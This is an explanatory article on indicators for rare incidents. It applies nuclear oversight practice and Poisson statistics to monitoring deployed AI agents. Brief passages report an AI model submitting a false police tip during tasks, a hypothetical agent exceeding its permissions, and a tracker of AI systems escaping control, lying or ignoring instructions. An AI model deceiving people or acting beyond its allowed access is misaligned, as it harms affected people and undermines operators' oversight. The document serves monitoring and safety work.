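# Performance indicators for monitoring deployed AI systems when incidents are rare

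## Why rare incidents are hard to track

A performance indicator is a measurement that an organisation reports at regular intervals and compares with thresholds set in advance. Crossing a threshold triggers a response, such as an extra inspection or a shutdown. Safety regulators rely on indicators most where accidents are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure of safety. For example, the US nuclear regulator sets thresholds for less serious events, such as unplanned shutdowns, rather than waiting for reactor accidents.

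Companies that run AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or editing files, as well as answer questions. It may complete many millions of tasks between serious accidents, and its operator wants to know before the next one whether it is becoming more dangerous. Testing before release gives only part of the answer. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) describes a bootstrapping problem in which assessing a system's reliability requires data that resemble its real conditions of use, but the obvious place to collect such data is the deployed system. The paper recommends starting with a narrow scope and widening it as evidence from real use comes in, which depends on someone measuring the right things after release.

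### The terms, applied to one agent service

A hypothetical company rents out an agent that manages customers' cloud accounts. The agent moves files, runs scripts and changes settings, and it completes 10 million tasks a month. The main fear is that it will permanently destroy a customer's records.

Suppose a company's AI agent performs 10 million tasks a month. These tasks are the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for an event to occur and the denominator of the event's rate. As an indicator, the company might report how often the agent attempts an action that its permissions do not cover. If the normal rate is 1 attempt per 100,000 tasks, or 100 a month, the company might require engineers to investigate at 1.5 per 100,000 and remove the agent's permission to delete anything at 3 per 100,000. It has to choose these thresholds beforehand, because a manager who has already seen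 a bad month can nearly always find a threshold that makes the month look acceptable.

The number of customers who lost records is a lagging indicator, a count of harm or failure that has already occurred. A leading indicator is a measurement that should worsen before serious harm occurs, and the company hopes that the agent's attempts to act outside its permissions are one. Whether they are depends on how accidents happen. If most losses come from the agent running a permitted command on the wrong folder, these attempts could fall all year while the danger grew. To check whether the attempts predict losses, the company would need data on actual losses, which it lacks.

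A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission check blocks it. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a real case that arguably fits. The AI company Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July 2026 the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police.

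A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to an accident. Analysts can score it by the probability that the rest of the path would follow. Suppose that destroying a customer's records takes three failures: the agent orders the deletion, the permission check lets it through, and the backup does not restore. A configuration error switches off the permission check for six hours, but the agent orders no deletions in that time. There is no incident to report and hardly a near miss, but the outage is still a precursor. If the chance of a destructive order in any six hours is 2%, and the backup fails 5% of the time, the outage had a 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, chance of leading to the loss of the records. A deletion order that the permission check refuses can also be a precursor, once analysts can estimate how likely the check and the backup were to fail together.

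### What a small count can show

Suppose now that the service destroys a customer's records about once a year on average. If every task carries the same tiny chance of disaster, independently of the others, the number of disasters in a year follows the Poisson distribution. Where λ is the expected number, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

If a service averages one loss a year (λ = 1), the chance of a year with no losses is 37%, of one loss 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. A service twice as dangerous (λ = 2) still has a 41% chance of one loss or none, while a service that stays at λ = 1 has a 26% chance of two or more. Comparing this year's count with last year's is therefore close to useless when losses are this rare.

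Noise shrinks relative to the count as the count grows. A Poisson count with expected value λ has a standard deviation of √λ, which is as large as the expected count when λ is 1 and a tenth of it when λ is 100. The company's 100 monthly attempts outside permissions would typically vary by about 10 in either direction, so a doubling to 200 would stand out in the first month.

A record of no events at all is easy to over-read. Say the agent has run n independent tasks without a loss, and the true chance of a loss per task is p. The probability of so clean a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with it, set that probability to 5%:

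(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the chance of loss were higher than this, a record with no losses would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons as a good approximation for n above 30, and traces it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* in 1983. A surgeon with no complications in 60 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a complication rate above 5%. Some textbooks give a slightly larger bound. A statistics note from the University of York uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 5% with 2.5% in the equation and raises the bound to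 about 3.7/n.

For the agent service, a first month without a loss gives an upper bound of 3 losses per 10 million tasks, which is 36 losses a year at 120 million tasks a year. A full year without a loss lowers the bound to 3 a year, and three years without a loss lower it to 1 a year.

Both assumptions behind these figures are doubtful for AI. Thousands of copies of an agent run the same model, so an input that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail, and 10 million tasks may amount to far fewer independent trials. Companies also replace their models often. Strictly, n returns to zero with each replacement, unless there is a good argument that the new model fails no more often than the old one.

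How long would the company need to notice that the danger had doubled, from one loss a year to two? It collects some years of data and raises an alarm if the total reaches a limit. The limit is the smallest count that an unchanged service would reach no more than 5% of the time, so the one-sided false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. The power of the test is the chance that the alarm goes off when the doubling is real. The exact Poisson figures are:

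| Years of data | Losses expected at the old rate | Alarm limit | False-alarm probability | Power against a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 4.1% | 79% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |

Ten years is the shortest period, in whole years, for which the power exceeds the conventional 80%. This calculation assumes the old rate is known exactly. A company that had to estimate the old rate from its own history, at the same one loss a year, would need roughly 18 years of data before the change and another 18 after it. The calculation also assumes the data are checked only once, at the end. Checking every year against limits like these would make a false alarm more likely.

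Large changes are easier to detect. If losses rose tenfold, there would be a 99% chance of the count reaching four within the first year. A count of serious accidents can therefore reveal a collapse in safety, but only after several accidents, and it will miss a slow decline.

The calculation depends on the number of events, so rare events require a longer wait. The same test takes ten months for an event that normally happens once a month and ten days for one that normally happens daily. This is the statistical case for tracking leading indicators and near misses, which happen more often than incidents. The company is somewhat less certain that it is measuring the right thing, but it gets an answer soon enough to use it.

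### Rare per conversation, or rare in the world

"Rare" covers two situations that call for different methods. In the first, incidents are a tiny share of use but numerous in total. For example, a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a month and behaves harmfully in one per million would produce about 1,000 cases a month, with a standard deviation of about 32. That is enough to track a trend, but the cases are hard to find. A team that reads 100,000 conversations picked at random has a 90% chance of seeing no cases, and could then conclude only, by the rule of three, that there were probably fewer than 30,000 that month. Because the data exist, the team can fix this by reading more conversations or by reading them more efficiently.

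When an accident is rare worldwide, such as an agent bringing down a national payment system for a week, the number of cases is already known, and searching more records will not turn up others. Pooling data helps somewhat, since ten similar services that report in the same way gather ten service-years of evidence each year. Beyond that, an estimate has to come from the steps that lead to the accident and how often each one occurs.

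An AI agent may try to exceed its permissions often enough for its operator to chart the attempts weekly, even if no attempt has yet caused a disaster. To estimate the risk of disaster from these counts, the operator also needs the probability that an attempt leads to one, which the counts don't measure.

### Why public incident totals are not rates

Because any one company has so little data, public collections of incidents look attractive. The best known is the AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020 for documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If the underlying yearly average had stayed the same, the difference of 129 would be about five times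 the standard deviation expected from Poisson variation, so small counts don't explain the rise. Something changed between the two years, but the totals don't show what.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that a count of harms can't be turned into a rate without a denominator, the number of opportunities for those harms to occur, and that nobody has this number for most uses of AI. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at detecting failures or readier to report them, or deployment may have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, but we can't tell from the count alone which of them apply.

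It helps to write the total as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

If use of AI, the share of failures that somebody noticed, and the share of those that somebody reported each grew by about 16% between 2024 and 2025, together they would account for the whole 55% increase, with no change in how often the systems failed. If use doubled and noticing and reporting stayed the same, the failure rate fell by 22%. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured the factors. The counts are probably at least a floor, as people often say for reassurance. The formula shows that this undercount distorts the trend only when the share of failures missed changes from year to year.

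The database's totals depend on the people who compile it, since human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. Totals for past years also change. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gave 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, 16 fewer than the later figure.

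The number of new entries in the AI Incident Database can rise even if harm has not become more frequent. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries between May and July 2026, over a third more than in either of the two previous three-month periods. The batch for November 2025 to January 2026, which Atherton also described, had 108, and the numbering implies 109 for February to April. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated election videos had prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Many other entries record old events, including a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The same warning applies to entries added since then. By 21 September the database's front page showed an entry numbered 1697, at least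 79 past the end of the July batch.

Other incident collections are also growing, and each selects incidents differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news in several languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The trend therefore depends on whether incidents are counted or divided by the volume of AI news. That volume is a poor denominator because it reflects journalists' attention much more than how widely AI is used.

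The steepest recent rise comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that looks for cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. It logged over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that such behaviour has to be looked for outside the laboratory, because laboratory tests can provoke behaviour that never occurs in real use. The cases come from posts on the social network X. As Eastern Eye (2026) points out, a case is counted only if a user notices the behaviour, recognises it as significant and posts about it, and most of those who did so this year were software developers. The figure could double in a month just because many more developers took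 up agents or because the subject was in the news. It could also double because AI systems were behaving worse, so the jump is a good reason to examine the cases themselves.

An incident count without a denominator can still be informative, so Santoro goes a little too far in calling it uninterpretable. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, and the make-up of a collection is sometimes more informative than its size. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers say they count only what somebody noticed and wrote up. AI reportedly did part of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 attacks, 13 of the 2025 attacks and 79 of the 2026 attacks. Wider publicity should increase reports of attacks with and without this feature,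 so it explains the change in proportions less well than the rise in the total. However, an attack that an AI ran by itself makes a better story and may get written up more readily.

Surveys offer another way to estimate incident rates, because the number of organisations that responded is known. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's total rose by 55%. Among the organisations that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. An organisation is a coarse unit of exposure, so the share reporting incidents could stay at 8% even if use and failures increased considerably within each organisation.

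Much of the work in measuring an incident rate is choosing the unit to divide by. This is easy for driverless cars, as Santoro notes, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Medicine has at least three candidates. The first is every output of the model, but a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds, most of which no clinician ever sees. The second is every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation. This would be the most natural unit if electronic health records reliably flagged such decisions, but most do not. The third is every patient encounter in which an AI system was running. This is easy to approximate, but it counts an encounter the same way whether the AI's role was trivial or decisive. The same harms give a different rate with each unit, and none of these rates would show that the AI caused the harms. Showing that requires a comparison with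 patients treated without the AI.

The agent service has the same choice between tasks, individual actions and hours of running time, all of which its logs can supply. Suppose customers start giving it longer jobs, and the average task grows from 20 actions to 60. If the chance of a mistake per action stays the same, mistakes per task roughly triple, so the per-task indicator crosses its threshold while the per-action indicator stays flat. The per-action indicator is more useful if the concern is that the model has got worse, and the per-task indicator if the concern is that each job now carries more risk. Both can be computed from the company's logs, so an outsider who has only a list of published incidents cannot calculate them.

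## Performance indicators at US nuclear plants

Every quarter, the companies that run US nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how often each reactor shut down unexpectedly and how many hours it ran, along with about 15 other measurements. The NRC compares each measurement with fixed thresholds, publishes the result as a colour, and uses the colours to decide how closely to inspect the plant. It can't judge plants by counting core-damage accidents, because the last serious one at a US power reactor was at Three Mile Island in 1979.

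### How the oversight process works

The NRC adopted this system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists three broad areas of safety: reactor safety, radiation safety, and protection against sabotage. Within them are seven "cornerstones". Four belong to reactor safety and roughly follow the course of an accident:

- initiating events, which are disturbances that start a possible accident sequence and call on safety systems to respond
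- mitigating systems, the equipment that responds
- barrier integrity, meaning the state of the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment building that hold radioactive material in
- emergency preparedness

The other cornerstones are public radiation safety, worker radiation safety and security. The NRC publishes 16 indicators, which cover every cornerstone except security. It withholds the security results to avoid helping an attacker.

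The companies collect the indicator data themselves, so the NRC also sends inspectors. Under a baseline programme at every plant, the inspectors check the reported data, examine matters that no indicator covers, and review how well the company finds and fixes its own problems. When they find a deficiency, the NRC estimates how much it matters to safety and gives it one of the same four colours used for the indicators.

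The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the manual chapter behind the thresholds, defines the colours roughly as follows:

| Colour | Meaning for an indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance within the normal range | The company corrects problems itself, and the NRC carries out only baseline inspections |
| White | Outside the normal range, with little loss of safety margin | The NRC may step up oversight, typically with an extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
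| Yellow | Significant loss of safety margin | The NRC has to act |
| Red | Unacceptable loss of safety margin | Stronger measures, up to an order to shut the plant down |

Even in the red band, the NRC expects some margin to remain before the public faces undue risk.

The NRC bases its overall response on a plant's indicators and inspection findings together, using them to place the plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. In the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the columns run from "licensee response", where the company handles its own corrections, to "unacceptable performance". If an indicator returns to green before the extra inspection is complete, the NRC keeps the plant in its column by substituting a finding of the original colour, so the company cannot avoid the inspection by waiting for the indicator to recover.

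### Choosing the indicators

An NRC task group picked the first indicators in the late 1990s. It looked for measurements that would meet the NRC's six criteria:

1. People could measure them objectively.
2. They allowed a risk-informed threshold to guide action by the NRC and the company. Risk-informed means based on estimates of how much each failure adds to the chance of serious harm, together with other judgements.
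3. They gave a reasonable sample of performance in the area concerned.
4. They were a valid and verifiable indication of performance in that area.
5. They would encourage appropriate action by the company and the NRC.
6. They left enough time to correct a problem before it posed an undue risk to the public.

The group rejected several obvious candidates. It dropped leakage from the containment building partly because plants measured it in different ways, some before making repairs and others only afterwards. It dropped a count of safety-system activations because the count didn't separate good plants from bad ones or add anything to the other indicators. It also turned down the amount of emergency training a plant had conducted, since completing training doesn't ensure that staff will perform well.

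### Unplanned shutdowns

An unplanned shutdown, or "scram", is a sudden halt to the chain reaction. Automatic systems can start one, and so can an operator in the control room. Frequent shutdowns suggest trouble with equipment, procedures or staff, and each is an initiating event. The indicator is a rate:

value = (unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters × 7,000) / critical hours in the last four quarters

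Exposure is measured in critical hours, the hours during which the reactor sustained a chain reaction. About a year of operation at 80% of capacity gives 7,000 critical hours. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor with two shutdowns in 6,500 critical hours scores 2 × 7,000 / 6,500, or 2.2, which is green. A third shutdown would raise the score to 3.2, which is white. Two shutdowns in only 4,500 critical hours would also be white, with a score of 3.1.

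The white threshold identifies plants that are unusual, but not necessarily dangerous. The NRC took each plant's highest recorded value and chose a round number that left about 95% of plants in green. It preferred this to the more familiar average plus two standard deviations, because a few very bad plants would have raised that figure and made the threshold more lenient.

The yellow and red thresholds come from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event frequencies and safety-system failure probabilities to estimate accident frequency. Analysts raised the frequency of shutdowns in models of a sample of plants and calculated the change in core damage frequency, the estimated number of reactor core damage accidents per reactor per year. The yellow threshold corresponds to an increase of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the red threshold to 1 in 10,000 per year. The analysts also checked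 that a plant at the white threshold would have an increase of less than 1 in 100,000 per year.

No regulation defines an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, so the NRC borrowed these limits from its guideline for companies that wanted to change a plant permanently. Under that guideline, an increase in risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year was unacceptable. The NRC reasoned that an uncorrected decline in performance amounts to a permanent change. This is sensible enough, but it means the limit is a policy choice, which the NRC then used risk models to convert into a number of shutdowns.

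A score of 25 would mean a shutdown about every 12 days of operation. The red threshold is this high because one shutdown adds very little risk, since the core is in danger only if several safety systems then fail. The NRC would have stepped in long before a plant reached red.

The white threshold can also miss a large increase in unplanned shutdowns. Suppose a reactor runs for 7,000 critical hours a year and normally has one unplanned shutdown. Its indicator turns white at four shutdowns, the same as the alarm limit in the cloud company's one-year test for lost records. If shutdowns follow the same distribution as in that test, the indicator has only a 14% chance of turning white in a year when the true rate has doubled.

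Apart from shutdowns, only the Mitigating System Performance Index, which tracks the readiness of safety equipment, has thresholds drawn from risk models. For the others, the NRC relied on past industry data, existing legal limits or expert judgement, and it set no red threshold for any of them. Some examples are:

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours | Over 3 | Over 6 | Over 25 | Industry outliers, then risk models |
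| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | Over 6 | None | None | Past industry data |
| Coolant leakage, as a share of the plant's limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None | Regulatory limit |
| Success rate in emergency drills | Under 90% | Under 70% | None | Past exercises and judgement |
| Share of key emergency staff taking part in drills | Under 80% | Under 60% | None | Expert agreement |

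### Does counting manual shutdowns discourage them?

Industry representatives objected to counting shutdowns that operators start by hand. They argued that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor, even when that is the safest course, if they know the shutdown will count against the plant. The indicator would then make the plant less safe, which would violate the NRC's fifth criterion.

The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months and decided to keep the original. It concluded that the replacement would probably miss some of the shutdowns that the original counted, and that fixing this would make the indicator more complicated and reporting more laborious. This is a fair reason to reject that replacement, but it does not answer the objection, because the pilot compared ways of counting and did not establish whether operators hesitate.

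The indicator counts manual and automatic shutdowns equally, so an operator who expects the automatic systems to shut the reactor down anyway gains nothing by waiting. The incentive to wait arises when the reactor might get through the problem without shutting down. It would be strongest at a plant that has already had two shutdowns in the past year, where a third could turn the indicator white and bring in more inspectors, though such a plant may also have the most reason to be careful.

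The indicator for unplanned power changes creates a similar incentive. It counts changes of more than 20% of full power that begin within 72 hours of staff discovering an abnormal condition, so a company could keep its score down by waiting until the fourth day to change power. Any rule that separates planned from unplanned work needs a cut-off, and this one at least gives staff time to plan a repair. Companies and the NRC argue over what counts. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, they produced the counting rules jointly and settle questions of interpretation in periodic public meetings.

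### Emergency drills

Emergencies at nuclear plants are too rare to show whether staff would handle one well, so the NRC measures their performance mostly in drills and exercises. Staff have to classify how serious the emergency is, notify the authorities outside the plant, and recommend measures to protect the public. The indicator is the percentage of these tasks that they completed accurately and on time over the previous two years, including any during actual events.

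The NRC originally planned a separate indicator for each task, but there was not enough data. It estimated that a typical plant would have about 60 opportunities a year. (Its breakdown doesn't quite match this total. Full-scale drills supply 28, and crew training supplies 24 by the NRC's multiplication or 48 by its printed sum.) Only about five of the 60 would be recommendations to protect the public, so a single mistake would move a two-year score for that task by ten percentage points. Combining the tasks gives about 120 opportunities over two years. The NRC accepted that the combined score would be less useful for diagnosing what had gone wrong, and it regarded that diagnosis as the company's job.

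To set the white threshold, the NRC reviewed inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997. It counted an opportunity as a success if inspectors had not reported a problem, which gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, or a success rate of 96%. It then subtracted one standard deviation, which it put at 9.7 points, to get about 87%, and rounded up to 90%.

The NRC calculated the standard deviation incorrectly by taking the square root of the average success rate, a method it acknowledged might not be rigorous. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard deviation of less than 2 percentage points for 120 independent opportunities, so the 90% threshold is more than three standard deviations below the average. If a plant's failure rate doubled from 4% to 8%, its score would have only about a one-in-six chance of falling below 90%. The threshold is therefore a rather lenient test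 for unusual plants, and is better understood as a standard that experts from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed was high enough.

A company can also raise its score by running more drills, because extra successes reduce the share of failures. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the score less meaningful, and the agency considered limiting how many drills could count. It decided against a limit because it wanted companies to practice more. Here the easiest way to raise the score also improves what the score is supposed to measure, at least if the extra drills are realistic.

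But a company could still put the same well-rehearsed team through every drill. The NRC therefore added the indicator of how many key emergency staff had recently taken part. A drill counts towards participation only if its successes and failures also count towards the performance score, so a company can't meet the participation target with easy sessions that nobody scores. There were no standard data for setting the 80% threshold, and some inspectors thought it too lenient to mean much.

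### The test against 17 plants

Before adopting the indicators, the NRC checked them against 17 reactors that its senior managers had already rated. Three were rated superior, four average, and four declining, and six were on a watch list of poor performers. The indicators could generally separate the poor reactors from the superior ones but were less effective at identifying average ones. Some reactors had earned poor ratings because of design faults or other problems for which no valid indicator existed, and the NRC expected inspectors to find these.

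This test was limited because the ratings were the managers' opinions, formed partly from the same kinds of events that the indicators count. Agreement with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of accidents would be. The indicators that agreed best with the ratings were unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems to work as intended. The NRC treats both as leading indicators but couldn't tie either directly to risk. The indicators that best matched the managers' view of how well a plant was run were therefore different from those most closely connected to core damage in the models.

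In a separate comparison for the radioactive release indicator, only four of the 11 poor sites entered the white band, and none of the six good ones did. A white result was therefore a good reason to suspect a problem, but a green result was much weaker evidence that there was none.

The NRC tested a later indicator, which counts shutdowns with complications, more directly by comparing it with events the agency had already identified as risk-significant. The indicator included every such event that involved a shutdown and had enough information on record. This suggests that it counts the right events, but it counts them only after they happen, so the test did not show whether it can give early warning.

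### Davis-Besse

One of the four average reactors in the 17-plant test was Davis-Besse, in Ohio. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went right through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold back the pressure, kept the coolant in at that spot.

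The coolant, which in this type of reactor contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid and corroded the steel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that a rupture of the lining would have caused a loss of coolant, and that the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed. A preliminary NRC analysis estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

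Davis-Besse received only green ratings from the start of the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000 until the discovery. The most relevant indicator was coolant leakage. Its white threshold was 0.5 gallons per minute, half the plant's limit for leakage from unidentified sources, and that leakage stayed below about 0.3 gallons per minute throughout. The company later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, one-twentieth of the white threshold.

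The indicator's threshold was half the 1-gallon limit, which the NRC had set in 1973 based on the best measuring technology then available. Neither figure reflected how small a leak could destroy a reactor lid, so the threshold was too high for this danger. Tests had shown that boric acid could eat through about four inches of steel a year at leakage rates too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. The NRC already knew that plants normally operated far below their limits and would rarely cross thresholds of this kind.

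Lowering the threshold would not have worked either. Staff calculate unidentified leakage as a small difference between large quantities of water, and the daily estimate can swing between positive and negative values, so a threshold of 0.025 gallons per minute would have produced constant false alarms. Comparing longer averages with the plant's history would have been more promising. Until mid-1998, unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse had been 0.06 gallons per minute or less. After repairs in 1999, it settled between 0.15 and 0.25, which was well inside the limit but at least two and a half times its old level.

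In the months before the 1999 repairs, leakage reached 0.8 gallons per minute, which would have turned the indicator white if the process had begun earlier. The NRC task force noted that this would have led to an extra inspection of the cause. Inspectors probably would not have found the corrosion, because most of the leakage came from a known fault in a relief valve and an NRC inspection report that year judged the repairs effective.

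It is also somewhat unclear which leaks the indicator covers. The NRC's current manual defines it by *identified* leakage, meaning leakage whose source the company has located, so a leak that nobody had traced would not count. The task force applied the threshold to unidentified leakage, so the rule at Davis-Besse may have been different.

Other symptoms were much clearer than the leakage figure. Filters in the plant's radiation monitors, which staff normally changed once a month, began to clog with boric acid in late 1998 and at times needed changing daily. In 1999 they also collected iron oxide, a sign that steel was corroding. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998 but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. A monthly count of filter changes would have shown a sharp worsening within weeks, but no indicator tracked it. The company came to treat the cleaning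 as routine maintenance.

NRC inspectors at the plant knew about most of this. They considered the symptoms one at a time, accepted the company's explanations, and did not know that together the symptoms could mean a corroding lid. The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. GAO found that the company's reputation as a good performer led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Good ratings therefore reduced scrutiny from the inspectors, which was a serious weakness because they were supposed to catch what the indicators could not.

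Investigators also concluded that the company had put production ahead of safety, restarting the reactor with known leaks and postponing for over a decade a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. No indicator measured this directly, and it is hard to see how one could, but a growing list of postponed repairs might be a rough substitute. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) describes how the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, now monitors more than 400 reactors each quarter using around 60 indicators, including signs that maintenance backlogs are growing.

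After the discovery, the NRC required companies to examine reactor lids much more thoroughly. The task force also recommended improving the indicators for barriers, and asked the agency to consider one that would track the number, size and duration of leaks a plant had found but not fixed. The leakage indicator has changed little. In the edition of the manual that took effect in January 2025, its thresholds are still 50% and 100% of the limit, and the entry for significant changes reads "None".

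### Results and revisions in 2025 and 2026

Almost every indicator is now green. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category in 2025. The other five were in the second category because each had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. These items can be indicators or inspection findings, so at most ten of the roughly 1,500 indicators across all the reactors were outside green at the end of the assessment.

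The NRC interprets the nearly universal green ratings as evidence that plants have improved since 2000, which is probably right. But the shutdown thresholds have not changed in that time. An indicator that is green at nearly every plant does little to help the agency decide where to look, and Davis-Besse's indicators were also green before severe corrosion was found in its reactor vessel head in 2002.

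In January 2025 the NRC replaced one of the indicators, the reliability of emergency sirens, because it expected local authorities to switch to the federal public warning system. The new indicator counts the times an emergency facility or piece of equipment cannot perform its function for more than 168 hours and the company has not arranged a substitute. One in a quarter turns the indicator white, and three turn it yellow.

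Inspections have changed much more. On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner process. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%, counting changes already made in 2025 and others proposed for security. The revision keeps the three areas and seven cornerstones, and the agency still plans to station at least two inspectors at every operating reactor, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC also expects inspectors to document fewer problems of very low significance, though companies must still correct these problems.

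Part of the case for the cuts is that some inspections took many hours and found very little. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026), by an NRC branch chief, lists what staff considered: the findings from each inspection procedure, the safety significance of the area, the risk of not inspecting it, and surveys of inspectors. The number of findings is the least reliable of these for rare faults, because a procedure aimed at them will find nothing in most years even if it is worth keeping. The NRC cancelled its inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion in September 2001 because inspectors seldom used it, six months before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse.

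## Combining sparse reactor data into risk estimates

A fault that occurs once in 50 years at a given reactor won't appear in most of its quarterly reports. Regulators can still estimate the danger by dividing an accident into steps, measuring how often each step happens, and combining the results. The NRC used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to set its yellow and red thresholds for unplanned shutdowns. It has also used the method to track the condition of safety equipment, to combine rare events from the whole industry, and to score single events by how close they came to an accident.

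### A reactor with two barriers

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid about once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. A backup generator should then start and run the cooling pumps, but it fails 3% of the time. If it does fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core without electricity, and this pump fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage is

0.02 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.000012 per year

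This is 12 accidents per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Staff can test the generator every month and count the failures, and the grid's history shows how often the power goes out.

A full assessment does the same for thousands of combinations of failures. Analysts start from each initiating event, work out which safety systems would have to respond, and estimate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. They then add up the frequencies of all the combinations to get the plant's core damage frequency.

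The model also shows how much each part matters. The Birnbaum importance of a failure is the change in accident frequency per unit change in the failure's probability. For the generator it is 0.02 × 0.02, or 400 per million reactor-years, which is how often core damage would occur if the generator never worked. If the generator's failure probability rises from 3% to 5%, accident frequency rises by 2% of 400, or 8 per million reactor-years. For an initiating event such as the loss of grid power, the Birnbaum importance is the chance that the event ends in core damage, which here is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0006.

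Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that in one power loss out of 500, the storm that brought down the grid also floods the room containing the generator and the pump. The chance of losing both barriers rises from 0.0006 to about 0.0026, and the accident frequency rises from 12 to 52 per million reactor-years. Monthly tests would not reveal this added risk, because it doesn't make either machine less reliable when the room is dry.

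### An index for safety equipment

US plants apply Birnbaum weights every quarter in the Mitigating System Performance Index, which estimates how much the recent state of a plant's safety equipment has raised or lowered its core damage frequency. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sets out the rules in NEI (2013), which the NRC lists among its guidance. According to this guideline, a simple count of safety-system failures is not enough because the systems differ so much in importance that nobody can assign a level of risk to the total.

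Each plant calculates the index separately for five systems: emergency power, high-pressure water injection, a system that removes heat while the reactor is still at high pressure, a system that removes the heat left after shutdown, and the cooling water that supports the other four. For each system,

MSPI = UAI + URI

UAI = sum of weight × (share of operating hours out of service − baseline share)

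URI = sum of weight × (estimated failure probability − baseline probability)

The unavailability index, UAI, covers time equipment spent out of service for maintenance, testing or repair. The unreliability index, URI, covers failures to start, open, close or keep running. Both use data from the previous 12 quarters, so a failure affects the index for three years.

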